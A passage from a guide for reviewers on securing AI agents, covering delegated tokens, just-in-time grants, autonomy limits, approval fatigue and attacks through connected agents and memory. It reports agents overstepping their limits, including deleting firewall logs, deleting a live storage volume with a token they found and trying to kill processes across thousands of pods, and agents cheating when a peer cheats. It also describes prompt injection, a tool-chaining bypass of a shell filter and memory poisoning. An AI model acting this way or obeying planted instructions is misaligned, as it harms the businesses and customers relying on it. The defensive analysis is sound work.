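| User's own session | Everything the user can reach | The user's | End the session and change any password the agent has, which interrupts the user too |
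| Delegated token | The part of the user's access that the token covers | The user's and the agent's, if the database records both | Revoke the token; the user's login still works |
| Shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account's | Change the key, then update every program that uses it |
| Agent's own identity | Whatever the shop grants that agent | The agent's, but not necessarily the user's | Disable that agent |

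An agent that runs in an employee's browser, or under their account on their computer, uses that employee's session. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user. Sharing the session also weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. If the agent issues a bad refund, the log will show the name of an employee who may know nothing about it. NIST adds that people now commonly give agents their passwords, and that a consumer website may have difficulty telling such an agent from its user.

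With a delegated token, the employee signs in and approves limited access, and the agent never sees the password. If the database checks both the employee's rights and the token, the agent can do only what both allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's patching agent used its own rights to delete firewall logs for an insider outside the IT group. A delegated token would have limited it to the insider's rights, which presumably did not allow the deletion.

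Delegation stops users from acting with the agent's authority, but outsiders can still misuse the user's authority through the agent. If the clerk's email assistant held a token from the clerk, a stranger could still send a message that gets the assistant to do anything the token permits.

Shared accounts create the opposite problem. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company-wide agent that uses the company's own credentials to help developers. A developer who can't open a certain code repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents, and so can an attacker who has taken over that developer's account. The reviewer can check for this by asking what happens when the least privileged user requests the most sensitive record. In an emergency, staff may also hesitate to change a shared account's key because doing so would cut off every other program using it.

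An agent's reach also includes any process it can start. Goel points out that a coding agent may run in a tightly restricted sandbox but be able to start a release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes code. The pipeline often has credentials for the live system, which a list of only the agent's credentials would not include.

Giving the agent its own identity makes it easier to trace and to switch off. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would recheck those facts at every critical operation. This would catch an agent with altered code, but not one deceived by prompt injection, which changes neither the code nor the model.

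An agent with its own identity can still be a confused deputy if it has more access than the people who use it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. At the shop, each request would identify both the agent and the user, and the database would allow only what both are permitted to do. A nightly job has no user, so it runs on the agent's own rights, which the shop should keep especially narrow.

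The word "identity" can also refer either to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards writers have not always distinguished the two. If the shop runs thirty copies of its agent under one name, the log can't show which copy issued a refund, and disabling that name stops all thirty.

However, Flanagan worries that if services exchange identifiers for agents, they could link one person's activities across unrelated sites, connecting a job search to a medical condition, for example. In its own logs, the shop needs to trace each action to a copy of the agent and an employee, but an outside supplier may need only proof that the request is authorised, not the employee's name.

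### How standing access builds up

Agents can end up with broad, permanent access without anyone planning it. At the start of a pilot, the team doesn't know exactly what the agent will need, so it picks a broad role. Unnecessary permissions then stay in place because they cause no errors, whereas a missing permission causes an error that someone fixes the same day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and warn that agents can also inherit roles nobody meant them to have.

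The pilot's credentials tend to last as well. NIST notes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. An API key is a fixed password for programs. It doesn't prove who is using it, and teams often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file.

A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the caller to prove that it has a separate private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it, even before it expires. DPoP doesn't help when an agent is deceived, because the agent's software has the private key too.

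A revoked token may keep working until it expires, because many services check its signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. The team must also revoke any refresh tokens, which the Drift thieves had taken too.

A stored permission decision can keep access open even after a token has expired. In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps calling account-management functions because it relies on cached decisions. Software caches decisions so that it doesn't have to consult a policy service about every call. It might check once, at start-up, whether the agent may use the account functions, and store the "allow" result. Every later call then goes through, even if the organisation has since withdrawn the permission or an attacker caused the request.

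The agencies recommend checking sensitive functions on each request, but a check helps only if it is narrow enough. In their scenario, the organisation had granted broad access at start-up, so a check that only looked up that grant would still have allowed the call. A useful check would compare the call with the open ticket, to confirm that the account belongs to that customer and that the ticket contains a reason to change it.

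Caching permission checks is reasonable for some low-risk reads. If the software reuses each result for fifteen minutes, an agent making sixty calls an hour could make about fifteen more after someone withdraws its permission. The shop could accept that for reading stock levels, but not for changing customers' passwords.

Finally, some agents keep their access after they are no longer needed. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually has their accounts closed, but nothing comparable happens when a pilot ends or an agent's owner changes jobs. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, found that responsibility for agents' access is often fragmented. NIST warns that other agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain wider access. In an adequate answer, every credential has a named owner and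 an end date, and expires unless the owner renews it.

### A just-in-time grant, step by step

Suppose a customer asks where order 5512 is. With just-in-time access, the agent starts with no permission to read any order and gets permission as follows.

1. **Task request.** The shop's case system opens a case and asks for access on the agent's behalf. It names the copy of the agent, the employee responsible, the case and the order.
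2. **Policy decision.** A policy service confirms that the case is open, that the order belongs to this customer, and that both the agent and the employee may read orders.
3. **Token.** The service issues a token that allows one operation, reading, on one resource, order 5512, for ten minutes. Only the orders database will accept it.
4. **Use.** The software around the model attaches the token to the query, so the token never enters the context. The database checks it and records the agent, the employee and the case.
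5. **Expiry.** After ten minutes the database refuses the token. If the agent still needs the order, the process starts again.

The case system makes the request because the policy decision would not limit access if the model could get a token for any order it chose.

If the shop had instead given the agent a one-year key with full rights over the same database of 200,000 orders, anyone who obtained it could read, change or delete all of them until the key expired or someone revoked it. With the token, they could read only one order, for at most ten minutes.

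That comparison is a little too kind to the token, because a busy agent receives many of them. The average number of orders open to it at any moment is

grants per hour × hours each grant lasts

At sixty cases an hour and ten minutes each, that makes ten orders, compared with 200,000. An attacker who controlled the agent itself would also receive each new token as it arrived, and so could reach about 600 orders over ten busy hours. With the year-long key, the same attacker could copy the whole database at once. With the tokens, the attacker has to collect orders gradually, which gives the shop time to notice.

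### What just-in-time access does not stop

As with the procurement agent, an attacker can still misuse a grant while it is open. If a case comes with a token for refunds of up to £50, and an instruction planted in the customer's message gets the agent to request a refund within that limit, the database will accept the request because the token is valid and the case matches.

Token expiry also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. The address on order 5512 stays in the context, and perhaps in the agent's saved notes, after the token stops working. An agent that can send email could disclose the address an hour later. The shop should start each case with a fresh context and control what the agent can send, because a shorter token lifetime would not prevent this disclosure.

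A deceived agent may also ask for more access. Planted text could make it appear that finding order 5512 requires the customer's payment history, or the records of ten other customers. SpruceID, a digital identity company, proposes sending such requests to a human or another authorised agent for approval, written so that the approver can understand them without the surrounding conversation. The approver should see the exact permission requested and the case details from the shop's own records, not just the agent's explanation.

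Some requests should fail no matter who approves them, so the shop can set a limit that no grant may exceed. This would prevent a customer-service agent from ever receiving permission to export the whole database. The shop should also treat requests for passwords as a warning sign. NIST points out that agents can ask users for more information, which could include their credentials, through elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting agents to tools).

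Some standing access remains even with just-in-time access, because the service that issues the tokens must be able to grant access to any order at any time. An attacker who took over that service would have everything the year-long key offered. That power is still safer with the service than with the agent, as long as the service is ordinary software that follows fixed rules and never acts on strangers' text.

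Goel notes that narrow tokens need extra infrastructure and can complicate work that crosses their boundaries. If the policy service goes down, the agent stops. Standing access may therefore be acceptable where it is narrow and the worst loss is small, as with a read-only login to a public product catalogue. Narrow tokens are worth the extra work for the customer database.

### NIST's project and the delegation standards

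NIST has no finished standard on agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and took comments until 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November.

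By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of those comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis. Galluzzo's announcement refers to a planned project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes it only as a potential project, and the NCCoE asks there for help in deciding its scope and whether a demonstration is the right approach. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI".)

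NIST has made more progress on related work. On 15 September it announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), and in October it followed its August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. It found a consensus that NIST's long-standing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

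The technical standards come from other bodies, and each does a different part of the job.

| Standard | What it does for an agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own identity |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a program request a specific operation on a specific resource, instead of a broad category such as "read orders" |
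| DPoP | Ties a token to a private key, so that a stolen copy doesn't work alone |
| AuthZEN | Gives applications a common way to ask an outside policy service for a decision |
| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the original authorisation along a chain of calls, with the aim that it narrows at each step |

NIST's August post presents WIMSE as still emerging and Transaction Tokens as a work in progress. Flanagan reports that WIMSE and OAuth were on the agenda at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Participants also held an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents, which is at an even earlier stage.

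These gaps don't justify keeping a year-long key. NIST says organisations can already issue dynamic, tightly scoped tokens that only the intended service will accept, which is most of what the shop's ten-minute grant requires. Waiting is easier to justify in consumer settings, where a company has little control over the agents its customers bring. NIST says work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user is in its early phases.

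### How much excess access do agents have?

Goel writes in a May 2026 paper that companies often give cloud-hosted agents more access than their tasks need. That is a plausible judgement from someone who works at Microsoft, but Goel doesn't measure the permissions of deployed agents. The paper's experiment tests what an agent does with excess access.

Goel gave five tools, including a shell and web requests, to an agent running on GPT-5.1, which is now an old model. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards and ten times with them, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily or reading a secret.

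| Scenario, without safeguards | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Used the shell when file tools were enough | 40% |
| Followed instructions planted in a repository | 90% |
| Read secrets stored in its environment | 100% |
| Ran a pipeline script that leaked secrets | 100% |

These percentages are rough because each comes from only ten runs. Four unsafe runs out of ten, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. Goel also built the scenarios to show the risks, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The shell result still shows an agent choosing a more powerful tool than it needed simply because the tool was there. Goel reports that light safeguards, such as removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced unsafe behaviour.

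Surveys cover real companies but record what respondents believe about those companies. The most detailed survey is *Agents Without Guardrails* (2026), by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). TechInformed reports that EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. EMA prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents.

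Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents have no excess access, but only 33% "actually enforce it". Both figures are self-reported. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* is more precise, reporting that 94% expressed "at least moderate confidence" and 32.7% said they provision agents with least-privilege access. It also quotes a Cequence executive who refers to 33% of agents, but EMA counted respondents, so a company with one agent counts as much as a company with a thousand.

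The two answers still show that at least 61% of respondents were moderately confident or better without saying that they use least privilege. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, the other two-thirds rely on broad standing permissions that they review periodically, rarely or never. Only 34.2% check an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts, so cached or standing decisions like those in the support-ticket scenario are probably common.

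EMA also found that 65% of respondents reported an agent acting outside its "intended scope or authorized access". Of all respondents, 29% reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss. The quoted phrase covers two different problems, because an agent that uses a permission for something its owner didn't intend has exceeded its intended scope but not necessarily its authorised access.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a similar share of organisations, 53%, reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which also sells agent security, commissioned the survey. If its respondents are right, the real permissions were wider than the intended ones, the agents found other credentials, or the controls failed. The figure doesn't distinguish between these access problems.

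The Cloud Security Alliance's identity survey also found that most agents lack a distinct identity and inherit existing permissions. The surveys are decent evidence that many security teams don't closely control what their agents can reach. They can't show how much unused access a typical agent has, because none of them compares the permissions agents hold with those they use.

A reviewer can make that comparison for a single deployment by having the team export every permission the agent holds and use several months of logs to list the ones it has used. If the shop's agent holds forty permissions and has used six, the team should have to justify each of the other thirty-four or remove it. Some will be necessary but rarely used, such as access to last year's orders during a product recall, and these are well suited to just-in-time grants. The team should also check the logs for the six it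 has used, because the agent may have read whole customer records when it needed only a delivery date.

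## How far can the agent go before someone stops it?

An agent can do harm even with a permission it needs, if it misuses that permission many times before anyone reacts. The number of times depends on the agent's autonomy, which is too vague to check as a single property. A reviewer can break it into five questions with definite answers. The table gives the answers for the shop's customer-service agent, which can issue refunds of up to £50 by itself.

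| Question | Shop's agent | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | Any customer's message, day or night | Schedules and event triggers |
| How many steps can it take unattended? | Up to 40 tool calls per case | The limit in the software, and the longest run in the logs |
| Which actions wait for approval? | Larger refunds, and any email that isn't a fixed notice | The rules in the gateway and the payment system |
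| How soon would someone notice a fault? | 9 a.m., when staff read the overnight report | The last real alert, and how long it sat unread |
| How long do stopping and undoing take? | Ten minutes to stop; most refunds never come back | A timed rehearsal |

If an employee starts every run, someone is at least present when the agent begins work. An agent that starts when a customer sends a message may begin when no employee is watching, such as at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, because an outsider chooses the time.

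The reviewer needs to know the number of steps in the agent's longest run as well as its typical one, because a team that plans its supervision around the typical run will have nobody watching the long ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. But by early January 2026, about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was recommending the product for tasks that run for hours.

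### Rate, loss and time

The damage an agent can do before it stops is roughly

actions per hour × loss per action × hours until the agent stops

The shop used a similar calculation to set its refund limits, but it counted only the hours until someone noticed, even though losses continue until the agent stops.

Suppose the shop has a second agent that places 20 stock orders an hour, and a fault makes it order £150 of unwanted goods each time. If staff notice after two hours and take another half hour to stop it, the shop has wasted 20 × £150 × 2.5 = £7,500. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response take an average of 15 hours, based on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. Over 15 hours, the shop would lose £45,000.

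Halving any of the three factors halves the loss, so the team can start with the one that is easiest to change. Setting a limit of ten orders an hour might take an afternoon's work, but halving a 15-hour response time probably means paying someone to watch the agent at night.

The formula doesn't help when a single action does most of the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so no one could have responded to an alarm in time. The team has to prevent or delay such an action. The formula also assumes a steady rate, but one command can affect thousands of machines. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs). An automated check flagged the command before it ran.

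### Stopping and undoing

To stop an agent, someone has to notice the fault, decide to act and make the stop take effect, and each step takes time. Many organisations doubt they would notice the fault. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

Deciding to stop an agent can take longer than detecting a problem. OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The review should find a named person who can stop the agent without asking anyone, and a list of the signs that require them to do it. Organisations can automate some of these decisions, but few do. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11% of respondents in another Cloud Security Alliance survey block the action automatically, 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

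Closing the chat window may not stop the agent. A working stop control prevents new tool calls, cancels queued ones, halts any other agents that this one started, and revokes its tokens. The control also has to be somewhere the agent can't alter it. AWS recommends a tamper-proof override for its most autonomous class of system. The team should also practice stopping the agent partway through a task, because an agent that halts between issuing a refund and recording it may issue the refund again when it restarts.

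AWS also recommends reducing an agent's autonomy automatically when something looks wrong, so that work can continue while people investigate. The shop's agent could go back to drafting refunds for staff to issue. A false alarm would then only create some extra work for staff, so the shop could use a sensitive alarm.

To make an agent's changes reversible, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping versions that allow a return to a known good state. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the lack of any rollback among the typical weaknesses of deployed systems. But restoring last night's backup also removes today's genuine orders. Recording each change the agent makes, along with the previous value, is better because staff can then reverse only those changes. The agencies also advise giving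 agents no write access to logs, which protects this record too.

### AWS's four scopes

AWS sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates them all with the task of arranging a meeting.

| Scope | What starts the agent | What it does | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person's request | Finds times when both people are free | The booking, which the person makes |
| 2. Prescribed agency | A person's request | Suggests a time and offers to send the invitation | Sending the invitation |
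| 3. Supervised agency | A person's request | Picks the best time and books it | Nothing |
| 4. Full agency | A summary of an earlier meeting, in which six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday | Finds a time and books it | Nothing |

In this example, moving from scope 2 to scope 3 removes the human approval, and moving from scope 3 to scope 4 removes the need for a person to request the meeting. In scope 4, anyone who spoke in the earlier meeting could influence the summary and so trigger a booking. This is harmless when the agent only books meetings, but it would be harmful if the agent could make payments.

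The scale works less well when one agent has different autonomy for different actions. The shop's agent starts work without an employee, as in scope 4, and issues small refunds alone. But it waits for approval before sending most outside email, as in scope 2. If the reviewer rates the whole agent as scope 4, even looking up a parcel seems to need the heaviest controls, while a scope 2 rating leaves out the unattended refunds.

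Mixed arrangements like this are common. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey about agents that exceed their scope, 53% of organisations ran agents autonomously on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. In an AWS post for public-sector organisations, a scope 3 system can also combine the two, handling defined events alone and passing riskier situations to a person. The scope label still doesn't identify which actions the system handles alone and which it passes on. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version of the matrix with several dimensions. A simpler fix is to record in the action inventory what can trigger each action and whether it waits for approval.

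### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step reduces harm only if the approver sometimes refuses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company reported 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

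The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an engineer protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that approval prompts don't work, because it sells agents that people want to leave running. But if a team's approvers did no better than these testers, an approval step would prevent only about a seventh of the expected damage, or about a twentieth in long sessions.

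People also switch off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. The reviewer should check the settings on the machines that run the agent, because the product's default may no longer apply.

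### How experience changes supervision

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

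Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder is more sceptical because experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The reasons for the interruptions support the sceptical reading. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Few of these interruptions were clearly attempts to prevent harm. The figures show that many users stay involved, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

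The study is also mainly about software engineering, where people can test and compare results before releasing them. A finance officer watching an agent make payments has no equivalent test.

### Fewer and better prompts

The most direct way to reduce permission prompts is to make more actions safe enough to run without approval. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox that limits what Claude Code can reach cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

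A team can also require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% were classified as irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would ask for approval about eight times. Because the classifications came from Claude and Anthropic couldn't see the customers' wider systems, a reviewer should use the team's own inventory to decide which actions are irreversible.

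Another option is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are presumably about the approach rather than safety, but people clearly read the plans. A plan can't cover everything, though, because the agent may discover halfway through that it needs to delete something.

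Prompts have to be easier to judge as well as fewer, because the paid testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

### What an approval has to show

An approver needs to see who or what the action will affect, exactly what the agent will send or change, and what will happen as a result. Suppose the clerk's email assistant asks, "Send the reply to the supplier?" By agreeing, the clerk approves only a description of the action, which the model wrote after reading the supplier's message.

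- **Recipient.** The clerk needs the full address, because the reply may be going to an address that merely resembles the supplier's.
- **Content.** The clerk needs the whole message and its attachments, because the right supplier could receive another supplier's bank details.
- **Effect.** The clerk needs to know that this address has never had mail from the company before and that nobody can recall the message.

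The effect matters most for technical actions. If PocketOS's agent had asked permission to delete a storage volume, identifying it only by its ID number, an engineer might well have agreed. To prevent that, the request would have had to state that the volume held live customer data, which the agent didn't know.

The software that carries out the action should therefore supply these facts. The agent can add an explanation, clearly labelled as its own. AWS recommends that an agent passing a decision to a person describe what it attempted, why it is uncertain and which options it suggests, so that the person doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

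An approval should also name one specific action. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user may have meant a different job, and the one the agent picked may have belonged to someone else. AWS recommends approvals that expire and carry a digital signature, so that software can confirm who gave them and reject old ones.

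### Automated approvers

A second AI model can review the agent's requests in place of a person. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for several of its plans. Anthropic tested the reviewing model on the same dangerous commands it had given the paid testers. The model blocked 89% of them, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Evidence from real use also favours automated approval, but it is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. Users chose the type of approval themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

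These results compare the automated approver with ordinary users, who often click through prompts, not with an engineer who carefully reviews one important request a day. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the approver let 17% through, usually because it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated approver suits the many small decisions that tire people out, but one that misses about one dangerous command in nine can't replace a cap or a withheld permission.

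### The October 2026 survey

Organisations are already removing approvals. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October. It found that 70% now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that a person had to approve a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

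*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey across ten markets by Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems. Of the respondents, 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% with letting it grant or revoke access permissions. An agent that can grant permissions may be able to remove its own limits, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

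The decisions behind the 70% figure could be as minor as labelling support tickets, so it is less alarming than it first appears. Being comfortable with an unsupervised action is also different from allowing it. The survey's figure of 76% for organisations with a security issue or warning sign includes cases where AI only recommended something risky. The 49% figure is more useful to a reviewer, because an organisation that can't trace an agent's actions will struggle to estimate how soon it would notice a fault or work out afterwards what to undo.

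### How much autonomy is acceptable?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents may behave unexpectedly, security standards are immature, and agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The agencies put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until practices mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since eliminating it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

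AWS accepts highly autonomous agents and makes the controls stricter as autonomy increases. It argues that an agent is valuable because it can adapt to new situations, so restraining it only through prompts works against its purpose. Fixed limits outside the model leave the agent free to adapt within them. In AWS's view, people still have as much to do when agents become more autonomous, but they spend less time approving actions and more time auditing them and maintaining the controls.

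Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action because it expects this to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers to judge oversight by whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, argue by contrast that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

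AWS and Anthropic, which both earn money when customers run more agents, argue against requiring human approval for every action. The data on approval fatigue support their argument, although most of those data come from Anthropic. The data don't show that monitoring works better than approval for an action that finishes in nine seconds.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a task low-risk. The shop could call its refunds low-risk because the caps limit the overnight loss to £1,000, but the same agent also reads customers' addresses, which is sensitive work. The agencies' detailed guidance is also more permissive than their main recommendation. It calls for human approval before an agent deletes critical records, but an agent confined to low-risk tasks should never need that approval.

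The agencies' advice is the better default for an organisation that doesn't know how long it would take to notice and stop a faulty agent. AWS's approach becomes reasonable once the team has measured those times and enforced limits outside the model.

### Raising autonomy gradually

Both sides recommend starting with little autonomy and adding more as evidence accumulates. AWS suggests beginning in scope 1 or 2, and the agencies want continuous evaluation to determine when to expand an agent's access and when to reduce it. Because autonomy varies by action, the shop should raise it for one action at a time. For refunds, it could use four stages:

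1. The agent drafts each refund and an employee issues it.
2. The agent issues each refund after an employee approves it.
3. The agent issues refunds of up to £20 alone.
4. The limit rises to £50.

A long run of approvals in the second stage is poor evidence for moving to the third, because the employees may have stopped reading what they approve. Someone else should check a random sample of refunds against the orders. If 300 sampled refunds contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, at a 95% confidence level. This result covers only ordinary mistakes, because an attacker could wait until the agent no longer needs approval.

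Giving the agent broad freedom at first and planning to restrict it later is riskier. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations intend to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The shop should also decide in advance what would move the agent back a stage. Any refund to the wrong card should do so, as should a new model or data source until the team has repeated its checks.

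## What changes when agents, tools and memory are connected?

The shop's customer-service agent can refund only the card in the order record. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that corrects customers' details, including that card. An attacker can ask the second agent to change the card, then ask the first for a refund. Reviewers who assess each agent separately might well approve both, because the first respects its limit and the second can't move money. To find the fault, a reviewer has to check who can change the records that each limit relies on.

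Tools can combine in the same way. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to agents. One of its tools runs shell commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. Another only writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a script, then use the first to run the script. The filter doesn't block this because it checks the command that runs the script, not the script's contents.

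### When one agent reads what another writes

If a support agent writes tickets that a finance agent reads, customers' words reach the finance agent, even though its list of sources may show only "internal tickets". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that sub-agents typically carry out instructions from the agent in charge without verifying them. An attacker who compromises one agent can therefore spread the attack through that agent's normal output, without access to the channel between agents.

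*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary connected software rarely interprets arbitrary text from another program as new policy, so it has less of this problem. The same paper describes a compromised agent that labels its messages as coming from a "Security Auditor", and the user's screen then displays that name with a trust badge. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend authenticating every call between agents, which makes a false name harder to use. But authentication only identifies the agent that sent a message and doesn't show who wrote the text in it.

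Agents also differ in how much a peer influences them. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in 420 teams, each with a silent, honest or deviant peer. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest peer, 78% with a silent one and 98% with a deviant one. Two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the peer's message. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message. Replacing one agent's model can therefore change how a connected system behaves, even if permissions stay the same.

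The six agencies recommend strict controls on handoffs between agents. For the finance agent, ordinary software could pass on only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. A customer could still lie about the reason but could not add an instruction.

### When memory carries an attack into later sessions

Starting each case with a fresh context doesn't remove a planted instruction if the agent has saved it in memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that a user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but if it stores the preference, it might leak every later invoice too.

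Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue. Each session started with a fresh context, so the text could reach later sessions only through memory. They also had a second model rewrite the text to suit each memory system. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack worked, using GPT-5.6 Luna.

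| Memory system | Original text, any later session | Rewritten text, first session | Rewritten text, any later session | Rewritten text, any later session, after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 19.4% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 4.3% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 25.8% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 9.7% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 24.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

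The last column comes from longer sequences that mix all four kinds of task, so the history may not explain the whole drop. In the Graphiti row, the rewritten text worked in only 4.3% of first sessions but in at least one later session in 30.1% of runs, so a single-session test isn't enough.

Storing the text and retrieving it are separate steps, and a defence can act on either. Graphiti stored the original text in nearly every run but returned it in only a third of later tasks. Mem0 didn't store it in about 40% of runs. Agents also wrote new memories that contained the attack, so deleting the first entry may leave copies. An adequate memory design records where each entry came from and lets staff find everything derived from that entry.

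Commercial assistants have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories that could influence later sessions. Checking each entry before saving it is only a partial defence, because some attacks in *MemPoison* (2026) are split across entries that do harm only when the agent retrieves them together.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving a lot of material helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The shop's agent handles short, separate cases, so it could work without saving anything from customers' messages by looking up facts in the shop's own records.

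### When a tool changes after approval

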